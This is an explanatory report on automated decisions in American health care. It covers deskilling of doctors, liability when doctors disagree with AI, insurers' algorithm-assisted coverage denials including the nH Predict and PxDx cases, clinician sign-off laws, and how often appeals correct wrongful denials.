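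FSMB tells doctors that they have a professional responsibility to "identify and eliminate biases", including those from algorithms. For this algorithm, an individual doctor could have met that duty only by asking what it predicted and recognising why cost was a poor measure of need. The question is useful, and a doctor who gets an evasive answer should report it. But only people with the data and access to the software could correct the algorithm. The researchers worked with the developer to add measures of health to the prediction, which reduced the bias by 84%.

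### Doctors who lose practice

A doctor's independent judgment is also a skill, and she may lose it if software does the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. It examines only colonoscopies that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after they had begun using it for other patients.

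All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so a decline of a fifth within months is worrying. But the comparison does not prove that AI caused it, because the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. The centres decided by date which examinations would use AI, so it is less likely that doctors chose easier patients for the examinations without it.

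A loss of that size could remove the benefit of human review. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 20 of the software's 50 errors but added 19 of her own, so she removed only one error overall. If her detection rate fell by a fifth, she would catch 16 and still add 19, leaving three more errors than the software made alone. Finding polyps differs from checking recommendations, so the figures do not carry over directly, but in this example even half that loss would make her review harmful.

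Doctors may not notice their own loss of skill. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that, in interviews the regulator commissioned, doctors who had recently used AI recognised its risks but felt confident about managing them. A test without the software would be a better measure of their skills than their confidence. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians included preventing skill loss in its August 2026 position paper. The WMA holds doctors responsible for keeping up their skills but also expects employers to provide simulations and regular practice. A doctor whose hospital runs the AI on every patient cannot arrange these herself.

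### The risk of being sued for disagreeing

The law may discourage doctors from using whatever skill they keep. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to imagine they were jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient, but when the AI had found it, 73% did. For lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%.

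The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but it looked more careless in some than in others. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even when she thinks it is a false alarm, which would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. In the brain-bleed case, participants were less likely to side with the patient when they were also told how often the AI raised false alarms, so a defence lawyer may be able to reduce the effect by presenting that rate. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but a doctor who wants to avoid being sued will still act on what she fears a jury would think.

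Following the software carries a risk too. The AMA warns that a doctor who says she did not know how a tool works will probably weaken her defence, and that her risk rises if the developer has told her little about it. In Britain, *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports that research by MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors against claims and complaints, found concern that badly introduced tools would leave clinicians responsible for errors in AI outputs. A doctor's best protection is to record her reasons for following or rejecting the software's advice, as the FSMB recommends, but this takes time that the software was supposed to save.

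The AMA would place liability on whoever is best able to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. It wants developers of autonomous clinical tools to accept liability and insure against it. When the US health department proposed a rule, now final, requiring "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms, the AMA opposed making doctors liable under it. An association of doctors has an obvious interest in that position, but it is right in the case of the cost-based algorithm, because a doctor had no data to find the bias, while the developer could correct it for every patient.

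## Does requiring a doctor's sign-off prevent wrongful insurance denials?

Few people object when an American insurer lets software approve a claim, because the patient gets the care and the insurer pays. But federal rules for some programmes, a growing number of state laws and insurers' own promises reserve many refusals for a doctor or another clinician. Such a requirement ensures that a clinician is involved, but it prevents wrongful refusals only if the clinician examines the case and can approve the care without being penalised.

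### Where a person looks at a claim

An insurer can refuse to cover care before treatment, through prior authorization, or during or after treatment, through a review. A refusal during treatment can force a patient to leave a nursing home or pay for the stay herself, and a refusal after treatment leaves her with a bill.

Software usually handles the claim first and often approves routine requests without human involvement. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states. Of these companies, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks ranging from disease management to prior authorization. The figure does not show how many used it to refuse care.

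UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, which reviews nursing home care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit with sworn statements from managers, describes how naviHealth handles cases that need human review.

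After a patient enters a nursing home, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, sets dates for reviewing the stay. On each date, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the home. The coordinator may approve more days but may not refuse them. A coordinator who cannot tell whether the patient still needs daily skilled care refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician, who makes the decision. If the director refuses more days, the patient gets a notice that coverage is ending. Patients get a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

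The time a doctor has for each case depends on how many cases other staff refer. About 1,960 coordinators and prior authorization reviewers work at naviHealth, alongside about 122 medical directors. If each of the 1,960 referred two cases a day, each director would have about 32 to decide, which allows 15 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. If they referred four a day, each director would have less than eight minutes per case. The company's memorandum does not include the actual number of referrals.

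### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna, another large insurer, gave its doctors far less time. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described Cigna's PxDx system, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to a medical director, who can reject many such claims at once. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed off on the rejections without opening the patients' files.

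Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Calling PxDx a simple sorting tool is fair, since a person needs no medical training to see whether a code is on a list, but in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing to the decision. And a patient who receives an unexpected bill may hesitate to have the next test.

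If 2% of the 300,000 rejections were wrong and no doctor opened a file, doctors would have signed off on all 6,000 errors.

Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx, alleging that the company's doctors denied about one claim a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. Cigna is contesting the case.

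### UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions

The dispute over naviHealth concerns the influence of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. According to Potter, it compares the patient with about six million earlier ones. No one has alleged that naviHealth's doctors decide in a second. Gene Lokken, one of the people the lawsuit is named after, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

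A prediction of this kind can be right on average but wrong for most patients. Suppose the software has the same data on five patients, who need 10, 14, 18, 22 and 36 days in a nursing home. The average is 20 days, so the software predicts 20 for each. If the insurer stops paying after day 20, the first three lose nothing, the fourth loses two days and the fifth loses 16. A coordinator who knows the fifth patient would approve more days.

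STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials* (2023) reports that the company pressed medical staff to follow the algorithm. According to the AI Incident Database's account of STAT's documents, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the projected days, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target reportedly faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that she lost her job for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

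On a 20-day stay, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is about five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to the average of a coordinator's cases, she could let one patient stay longer only if others left early. In the earlier model of a reviewer's incentives, the target corresponds to a large *k*, the penalty for departing from the software's output.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In its memorandum, UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff plan a patient's discharge, for example when they arrange home care or order safety equipment. It says that only medical directors deny care, and that they do so without relying on the tool. The company has also agreed to produce documents showing that the directors' pay does not depend on how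 many requests they approve or deny.

The same memorandum describes two ways the tool could still affect refusals. Coordinators use it to help set review dates for a stay, although they can choose other dates. And from 2019 until May 2023, the workflow had staff run an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing home admission to a medical director. According to Medical Xpress (2023), a sample report in the original complaint includes a line saying that it went to the patient's health plan "for consideration in authorizing care". This doesn't prove that a doctor relied on a report, but experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that people can see a recommendation without being influenced by it.

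The targets could also raise the number of refusals even if no doctor sees a prediction. Suppose coordinators refer 100 of 1,000 patients and the medical directors refuse half of those referred, making 50 refusals. If fear of missing a target leads coordinators to refer 250, and the directors still refuse half, there are 125 refusals, all made and signed by doctors rather than the software. The directors could prevent most of this increase by noticing that the extra 150 patients have stronger cases. If they refused only 10% of those 150, there would be 65 refusals in all, but they would need enough time to read two and a half times as many files.

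A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, which began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the patients' account, but it does not show how much of the increase nH Predict caused. The figures include requests for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth says it does not use the tool. The subcommittee also described other software at the company, including an "auto authorization model". A higher denial rate could in principle also mean that the insurer had started to refuse care it should not have been paying for.

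The most widely repeated number in the case is much weaker evidence. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the companies know nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter explains that this is the share of challenged denials later reversed, not the share of all predictions that were wrong. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrongful, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

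### A lawsuit about who made the decision

Patients and their families filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They made many claims under state law, but federal Medicare law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed all but two claims, both based on the insurance contract.

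Those claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The judge wrote that the court would only have to examine whether the company "complied with its own written documents", as quoted in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). It would not have to decide what Medicare covers. He also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's appeals process, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025). In Australia, the expectation that people exhaust other remedies first had helped to keep Robodebt out of court for years.

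An insurer whose documents promised nothing about who decides would probably have escaped these contract claims. The claims also don't address whether a denial was medically right, which matters most to a patient. If UnitedHealth shows that a doctor properly made each decision, it should win on this point even if some of the decisions were medically wrong.

Because the case depends on who decided, the plaintiffs asked for documents about how naviHealth manages its staff. The company objected that coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant, since coordinators cannot refuse care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March. She reasoned that a change in incentives, discipline or evaluations when the company started using nH Predict would be directly relevant to the claims. She ordered the company to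 produce such records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital, but not for naviHealth's other employees. The order covers records from November 2017 onwards, almost two years before UnitedHealthcare's plans began using the tool.

Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and to name the board's members. The company had argued that breaking an internal policy is not a breach of contract, but she held that its oversight of the tool was directly relevant to the allegations against it. If the board examined how coordinators used the predictions, its documents may show whether anyone in the company thought the predictions were determining the outcome of cases. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it expected nH Predict to save money and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions.

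Elkins refused some requests, so UnitedHealth does not have to disclose nH Predict's source code, data or rules, the medical guidelines behind it, or documents on whether it meets generally accepted medical standards. These limits follow from the contract claims, but the lawsuit may therefore end without any outsider having tested the predictions. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* stresses how much of the material UnitedHealth must disclose had been hidden from the hospitals and nursing homes affected. The order settles only what the company must disclose, and no court has yet found that nH Predict decided anyone's claim.

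InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April 2026, to produce the documents. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class-action status and set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Both dates may be pushed back. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and told the two sides to propose new dates for other steps.

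At the same hearing she let UnitedHealth add a filed-rate defence, which could limit what it pays. Under the filed-rate doctrine, courts generally refuse to second-guess a price that a company has filed with its regulator. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) measures the plaintiffs' loss partly by the premiums, arguing that members paid for human review they did not get, so the insurance was worth less than its price. The plaintiffs reply to the defence that the doctrine should not protect a practice the regulator never knew about.

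Mealey's' *Judge* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky has allowed similar claims to proceed against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, for much the same reasons.

### Which rules would catch a one-second approval?

Medicare Advantage plans must also follow federal regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, which KFF has summarised. A plan may not decide whether care is medically necessary with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. The guidance allows a plan to use software to help predict the length of a stay, as nH Predict does, but the plan may not end care on the prediction alone.

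Several states have their own rules for utilization review. KFF's survey of laws enacted by 28 April 2026 gives examples from Alabama, California, Illinois, Maryland, Texas, Utah and Washington, and Arizona also has a law on doctors' review of denials. The rules vary, and some don't affect how a doctor reads a file. Utah, for example, requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, and Washington requires them to apply it fairly and without discrimination.

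Suppose software marks requested care as unnecessary, and a licensed doctor confirms the denial after one second without opening the patient's record.

| Rule | What it requires | Would it catch the one-second approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as unnecessary, and an automated process may not be the sole basis | Doubtful, because a qualified person formally decided |
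| Alabama | An insurer that uses AI must base its decision on the patient's clinical history and circumstances | Not if the software had taken these into account |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Probably, if the software's mark counts as part of the decision |
| Medicare Advantage | The decision must consider individual circumstances, and a professional must review a denial | Probably, if "review" means more than a click |
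| California | A qualified clinician must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Yes |
| Arizona | A medical director must use "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | Yes |

Laws that specify what the doctor has to do are stronger than those that specify only who the doctor must be or what the software may use. Arizona's wording has the further advantage of covering a nurse's recommendation as well as a computer's, so a medical director who automatically accepted every referral from a coordinator under pressure would break the law.

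Insurers may be able to avoid even the stronger laws by giving a different reason for the refusal. KFF observes that almost all the state laws deal with decisions on medical necessity and do not necessarily cover administrative ones, such as whether the plan excludes a service. A denial based on a mismatch between a diagnosis and a test could count as either kind, depending on how the insurer words its letter.

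Enforcing a sign-off requirement also depends on someone discovering the one-second approvals. The patient sees a letter with a doctor's name on it, but the time the doctor spent is recorded only in the insurer's system. The public learned about PxDx because ProPublica obtained internal documents. Texas allows its insurance commissioner to inspect an insurer's use of automated decision systems at any time. Such inspections could do more to enforce the rule than a stricter definition of review. At least 25 states have also issued guidance based on a 2023 model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under the model, regulators can ask insurers how their AI systems work and what outcomes they produce.

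A two-minute review would be much harder to judge, because a doctor might need only two minutes for a simple case. The log would look the same if she had spent that time on something else.

### Patients whom state laws do not reach

California's rules on clinician review apply when an employer buys insurance for its workers. They probably do not apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law on workplace benefits, exempts these self-funded plans from most state insurance law. Two Californians with cards from the same insurer may therefore have different rights. KFF reports that most workers with insurance through an employer are in self-funded plans.

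ERISA gives members of employer health plans a more general protection, the right to a "full and fair" review of a claim. Neither the Department of Labor nor Congress has said what this means when software is involved. People who run a plan must also act in its members' interests and monitor the companies they hire, but KFF notes that members have so far failed to win cases against employers over the running of health plans.

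The department has had more success. It sued a large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk, through an automated process, without checking medical necessity in each case. The administrator settled and set up a fund to compensate patients. So a rule written without AI in mind can apply to automated denials, but the case depended on a federal agency deciding to bring it.

State laws do not reliably protect Medicare Advantage members either, because they are subject to the same federal override that ended most of the claims in *Lokken*. For Medicaid plans, a federal rule requires that any decision to refuse a service be made by "an individual" with suitable expertise. The rule does not mention AI, and it might be satisfied if such a person spent one second approving a denial.

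Congress could narrow the states' role further. In its AI framework, the Trump administration asks Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department group to challenge such laws in court. The framework would leave general consumer protection in place, but it is unclear whether a clinician-review law would count as consumer protection or as an AI law. A state could reduce the risk by regulating the denial rather than the software. A law that allows only a doctor to deny care, and only after reading the patient's record, regulates insurance regardless of what software the insurer uses.

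Congress had not acted on the framework by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major federal proposals on advanced AI. None has passed, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has seldom required approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began testing prior approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers 13 services that the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, including some injections for back pain. Technology companies run the reviews with AI. Medicare's managers have promised that licensed clinicians, not machines, will make the final decision to refuse.

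Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported in June that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He went back about a month later and got the injection, having driven ten hours over the two trips. His clinic then asked him to come in a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, but he did not go.

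Stories like Curry's do not show how often WISeR refuses care or how often it is wrong, and patients whose approvals go smoothly have less reason to talk to a reporter. Some of the confusion may also fade as clinics get used to the forms. But his case shows that a rule covering only refusals can miss delays. Nobody refused Curry's injection, so no doctor had to sign anything, and he still waited a month in pain. California's law is unusual because it forbids software from delaying care, as well as denying it, on grounds of medical necessity.

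The way Medicare pays the contractors makes the clinicians' role more difficult. Each company gets a share of the spending its reviews avert, adjusted for its scores on quality measures. Suppose the share is 15% and a procedure costs Medicare $2,000. The company earns $300 if the patient never has the procedure and nothing if she does. If a careful doctor spends an hour on ten doubtful refusals and turns them into approvals, the company loses up to $3,000 and must also pay for the doctor's time. The quality adjustment and the wish to keep the contract give the company reasons to avoid wrongful refusals, but the strength of those reasons depends on whether Medicare checks the refusals itself.

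Private insurers have a similar incentive. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage plan a set amount for each member, so the plan generally keeps what it does not spend on care. Even if UnitedHealth is right that its medical directors' pay does not depend on refusals, other people in the company, which gains from lower spending, set the directors' workload and the coordinators' targets.

### The insurers' case for automation

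Insurers have good reasons to review care and to use software for it. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that Medicare pays for a nursing home stay only if the patient needs daily skilled care that she cannot practically get elsewhere, so someone has to check whether each patient meets that test. Medicare's managers have also described such reviews as an important way to coordinate care and reduce inappropriate treatment. Software can approve in seconds what might take a person days, which helps patients waiting for surgery.

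Hospitals and doctors use AI too. KFF describes tools that write up visits and assign billing codes that bring in more money. An insurer that had to examine every claim by hand would struggle to keep up, and its members would pay for the extra staff through higher premiums.

These arguments support automatic approvals far better than automatic refusals. If software wrongly approves a $200 test, the insurer loses $200, but if it wrongly ends a nursing home stay, the patient may go home before she can walk safely. Insurers could automate approvals and put the time saved towards giving doctors enough time to review refusals.

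In 2025 many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review every prior authorization request refused for clinical reasons. The industry described this as an existing practice that its members would continue. The pledge is voluntary and sets no minimum for what counts as a review. It would not apply to PxDx, which is used to reject claims after the patient has had the test. It would also change little at naviHealth, which says a physician already makes every refusal.

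### Oliva's proposal to test the software

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, wants regulators to review coverage algorithms before insurers use them. In *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms* (2025) and related writing, she argues that these algorithms can affect a patient's treatment as much as the software doctors use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks many medical AI tools for safety and effectiveness, but insurers can use a coverage algorithm without any such test and keep its workings secret. Oliva wants the FDA to review these algorithms because it has medical experts and could set a single national standard.

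Insurers can reply that they decide only what to pay for, as the medical director John Murphy argued when Arizona's medical board investigated him. The objection is stronger here than in his case, because the FDA's authority over devices covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and a program that decides on payment may not qualify. Oliva accepts that Congress may have to change the definition of a device. She suggests that Medicare and the states could require independent tests in the meantime.

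Outside testers with thousands of records could find errors that no medical director can see in one file, without relying on patients to appeal. A federal standard could also protect members of self-funded plans and Medicare Advantage, whom state laws mostly do not cover.

Testing the program would not be enough, though. A tool that predicted 20 days for each of the five patients in the earlier example would pass a test of average accuracy, because their stays average 20 days. The fifth patient would lose 16 days of care only if the insurer treated the average as a limit, for instance by penalising coordinators whose patients stayed longer. An FDA reviewer would have to ask for the code and also for the documents setting staff targets, which UnitedHealth argued were irrelevant.

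## How many wrong decisions does the right to appeal correct?

Once an insurer has denied care, correcting a mistake usually depends on the patient or her doctor. Someone has to learn of the decision, understand it well enough to object, appeal before the deadline and win. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is the product

*l* × *u* × *a* × *w*

If 90% of wrongly refused people learn of the decision, 70% of those people understand it, 30% of those who understand it appeal in time, and 80% of those appeals succeed, then appeals correct 15% of the wrong decisions. Winning every appeal would raise that only to 19%, while doubling the share of people who appeal would raise it to 30%.

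Even learning of a decision can be difficult. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta, 2024) reports that 45% of insured working-age Americans had been charged for care they thought was free or covered. Some may have paid without realising there was a decision to contest.

### Appeals in American health insurance

The fullest figures come from Medicare Advantage. Its insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, so appeals changed about 9.3% of all denials.

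Figures for 2025 cover only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the overturn rate at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% on the federal marketplace, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The 67% leaves out appeals over urgent requests and weights six companies by their membership, so it does not necessarily mean that the rate fell from 80.7%. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the 9.3% cannot be updated.

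Appeals are much rarer when an insurer refuses to pay for care the patient has already had. Marketplace insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these, or 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Appeals reversed about one denial in a thousand. Many of the other denials needed no appeal, for instance because the claim was a duplicate or because the hospital filed a new claim and got paid.

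People's own accounts suggest that they challenge denials far more often. In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey, *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, 21% of privately insured adults said an insurer had denied care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of those said they had challenged the decision. People probably remember a denied scan better than a rejected duplicate bill, and some may count a phone call as a challenge.

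### A disability benefit in Britain

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in Britain with the extra costs of a disability. Officials decide claims after an assessment, so PIP figures show how an appeal route works, but not how well software decides claims. Claimants must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look again at a decision, a step called mandatory reconsideration, before they can go to a tribunal.

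Of 780,000 claims in 2019/20, the department changed its decision on 92,200 at reconsideration, and claimants won another 59,400 on appeal, according to *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024). Together these make up about one claim in five. The share of unfavourable decisions that were changed must be higher, because the 780,000 include claims from people who got what they asked for.

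DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* reports that tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of initial decisions. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that claimants won 64% of PIP appeals in one quarter. The first figure is much lower because most decisions never reach a tribunal. Even among people who had been through reconsideration, only 34% went on to appeal.

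The department also conceded 19% of appeals against initial decisions and 45% of appeals against reviews of existing awards before they reached a hearing. A concession spares the claimant a longer wait, but the tribunal then never rules on the error.

### What an overturn rate leaves open

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 120 of the denials and the insurer reverses 96. The overturn rate is 80%, but the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.6% (96 denials), if the 880 that nobody appealed were all correct, to 97.6% (976 denials), if they were all wrong. The alleged "90% error rate" of nH Predict is compatible with an even wider range of true error rates.

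Patients who appeal are not a random sample, so the error rate among appealed denials could overstate or understate the rate among all denials. If people mostly appeal when their doctor tells them the denial is an obvious mistake, the uncontested denials contain fewer errors. But if many people with good cases are too ill or discouraged to appeal, the uncontested denials could contain many errors.

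The limits of 9.6% and 97.6% assume that every appeal reaches the right result. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the original request lacked a document. In that case, the insurer's first decision was reasonable given the documents it had, and the true share of wrong decisions could be below 9.6%. The share could also be above 97.6% if the insurer wrongly rejected some of the 24 failed appeals.

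Comparing overturn rates can mislead too. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services examined requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, the kind of nursing home at issue in the *Lokken* lawsuit. Its report *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals. The last column of the table below is the product of the two before it.

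| Type of decision | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

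Insurers reversed nearly all the appealed denials for nursing facilities but little more than a third of those for long-term hospitals. Patients appealed hospital denials twice as often, however, so the share of all denials reversed on appeal was similar, at 17% for nursing facilities and 13% for long-term hospitals. Hospital appeals may have succeeded less often because a higher appeal rate brings in weaker cases, although the rules for these kinds of care also differ.

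UnitedHealth's naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers reviewed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Such a high rate suggests that first reviewers were missing documents or misjudging cases, or that the company rarely thought a contested denial was worth defending. Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, accused the investigators of ignoring wide variations in the cost and quality of such care. Those variations may justify checking requests carefully, but they don't explain why insurers reversed almost every denial that a patient challenged.

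### An audit that sampled the denials

Finding the true error rate requires checking a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes such an audit. Investigators drew 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 were usable. Coding specialists compared each one with the coverage rules. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and the investigators counted the care as necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

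An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for them. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 8.9% to 19.3%. Even the top of that range is far below the 80% overturn rate, so the overturn rate greatly overstates how often denials were wrong. The 13.3% estimate still implies about 1,630 wrongful denials in one week, or roughly 85,000 a year at these insurers.

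In the audit, insurers had reversed about 21% of the wrongful denials within three months, mostly after appeals. That estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of cases. Every wrongful denial in the sample that someone had appealed was reversed, so the obstacle was getting people to appeal.

Insurers corrected a larger share of their errors in disputes over bills, reversing about 35% of wrongful payment denials within three months. In those cases a doctor or hospital had already provided the care and stood to lose the money, so a professional organisation had a reason to pursue the dispute. The samples are too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

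One of the payment errors occurred because software chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when investigators asked for the file. It then paid the $108 owed and told them that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. An appeal could have recovered the $108 without anyone checking for other affected claims.

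AHIP replied that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the investigators objected to only 33 of the 247 denials, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). Both points are true and together suggest that insurers wrongly denied fewer than one request in a hundred. A better objection is that Medicare's guidance was unclear about whether insurers could add their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, so some of those 33 denials may have been permissible.

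Since 2024, a rule has barred Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare in what they cover, so the error rate may have changed. The 2026 reports do not show whether it has, because they count denials and appeals but do not check a sample of files for errors.

### Who appeals and who gives up

There is little direct evidence on how income, illness or language affects appeals. Medicare Advantage and marketplace insurers report totals but not the circumstances of the people who appealed. When the Commonwealth Fund asked people why they had not challenged a denial, many thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. Oscar, a man in his thirties, paid for a laboratory test because he feared a dispute would damage his credit record. Such fears probably affect people with little money more, but the published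 results do not show how much more.

Many insured people do not know they have a right to an outside review, and low income does not fully explain the differences in awareness. In a 2023 KFF survey, 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew about this right, compared with 45% of those on Medicaid, which serves people with low incomes, and 58% of those on Medicare.

Illness can stop people from appealing. Disability Rights UK, a campaign group, says many disabled people feel unable to challenge PIP decisions because they fear the process would harm their mental health. But the long-term hospital patients in the table were among the sickest, and their denials were appealed most often. Perhaps the hospitals treating them filed many of those appeals. If so, having someone else who can appeal on a person's behalf matters more than how ill that person is.

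The effect of language is even harder to assess. The Commonwealth Fund interviewed people only in English and Spanish, so its results leave out people who speak neither language and may struggle most with a denial letter.

### Harm during the wait

A successful appeal can come too late to prevent harm. An 81-year-old patient in the 2022 audit had cancer of the womb lining and needed a CT scan to show how far it had spread. The insurer denied the scan although the file already contained enough evidence, and the patient's doctor needed five weeks to get the decision reversed.

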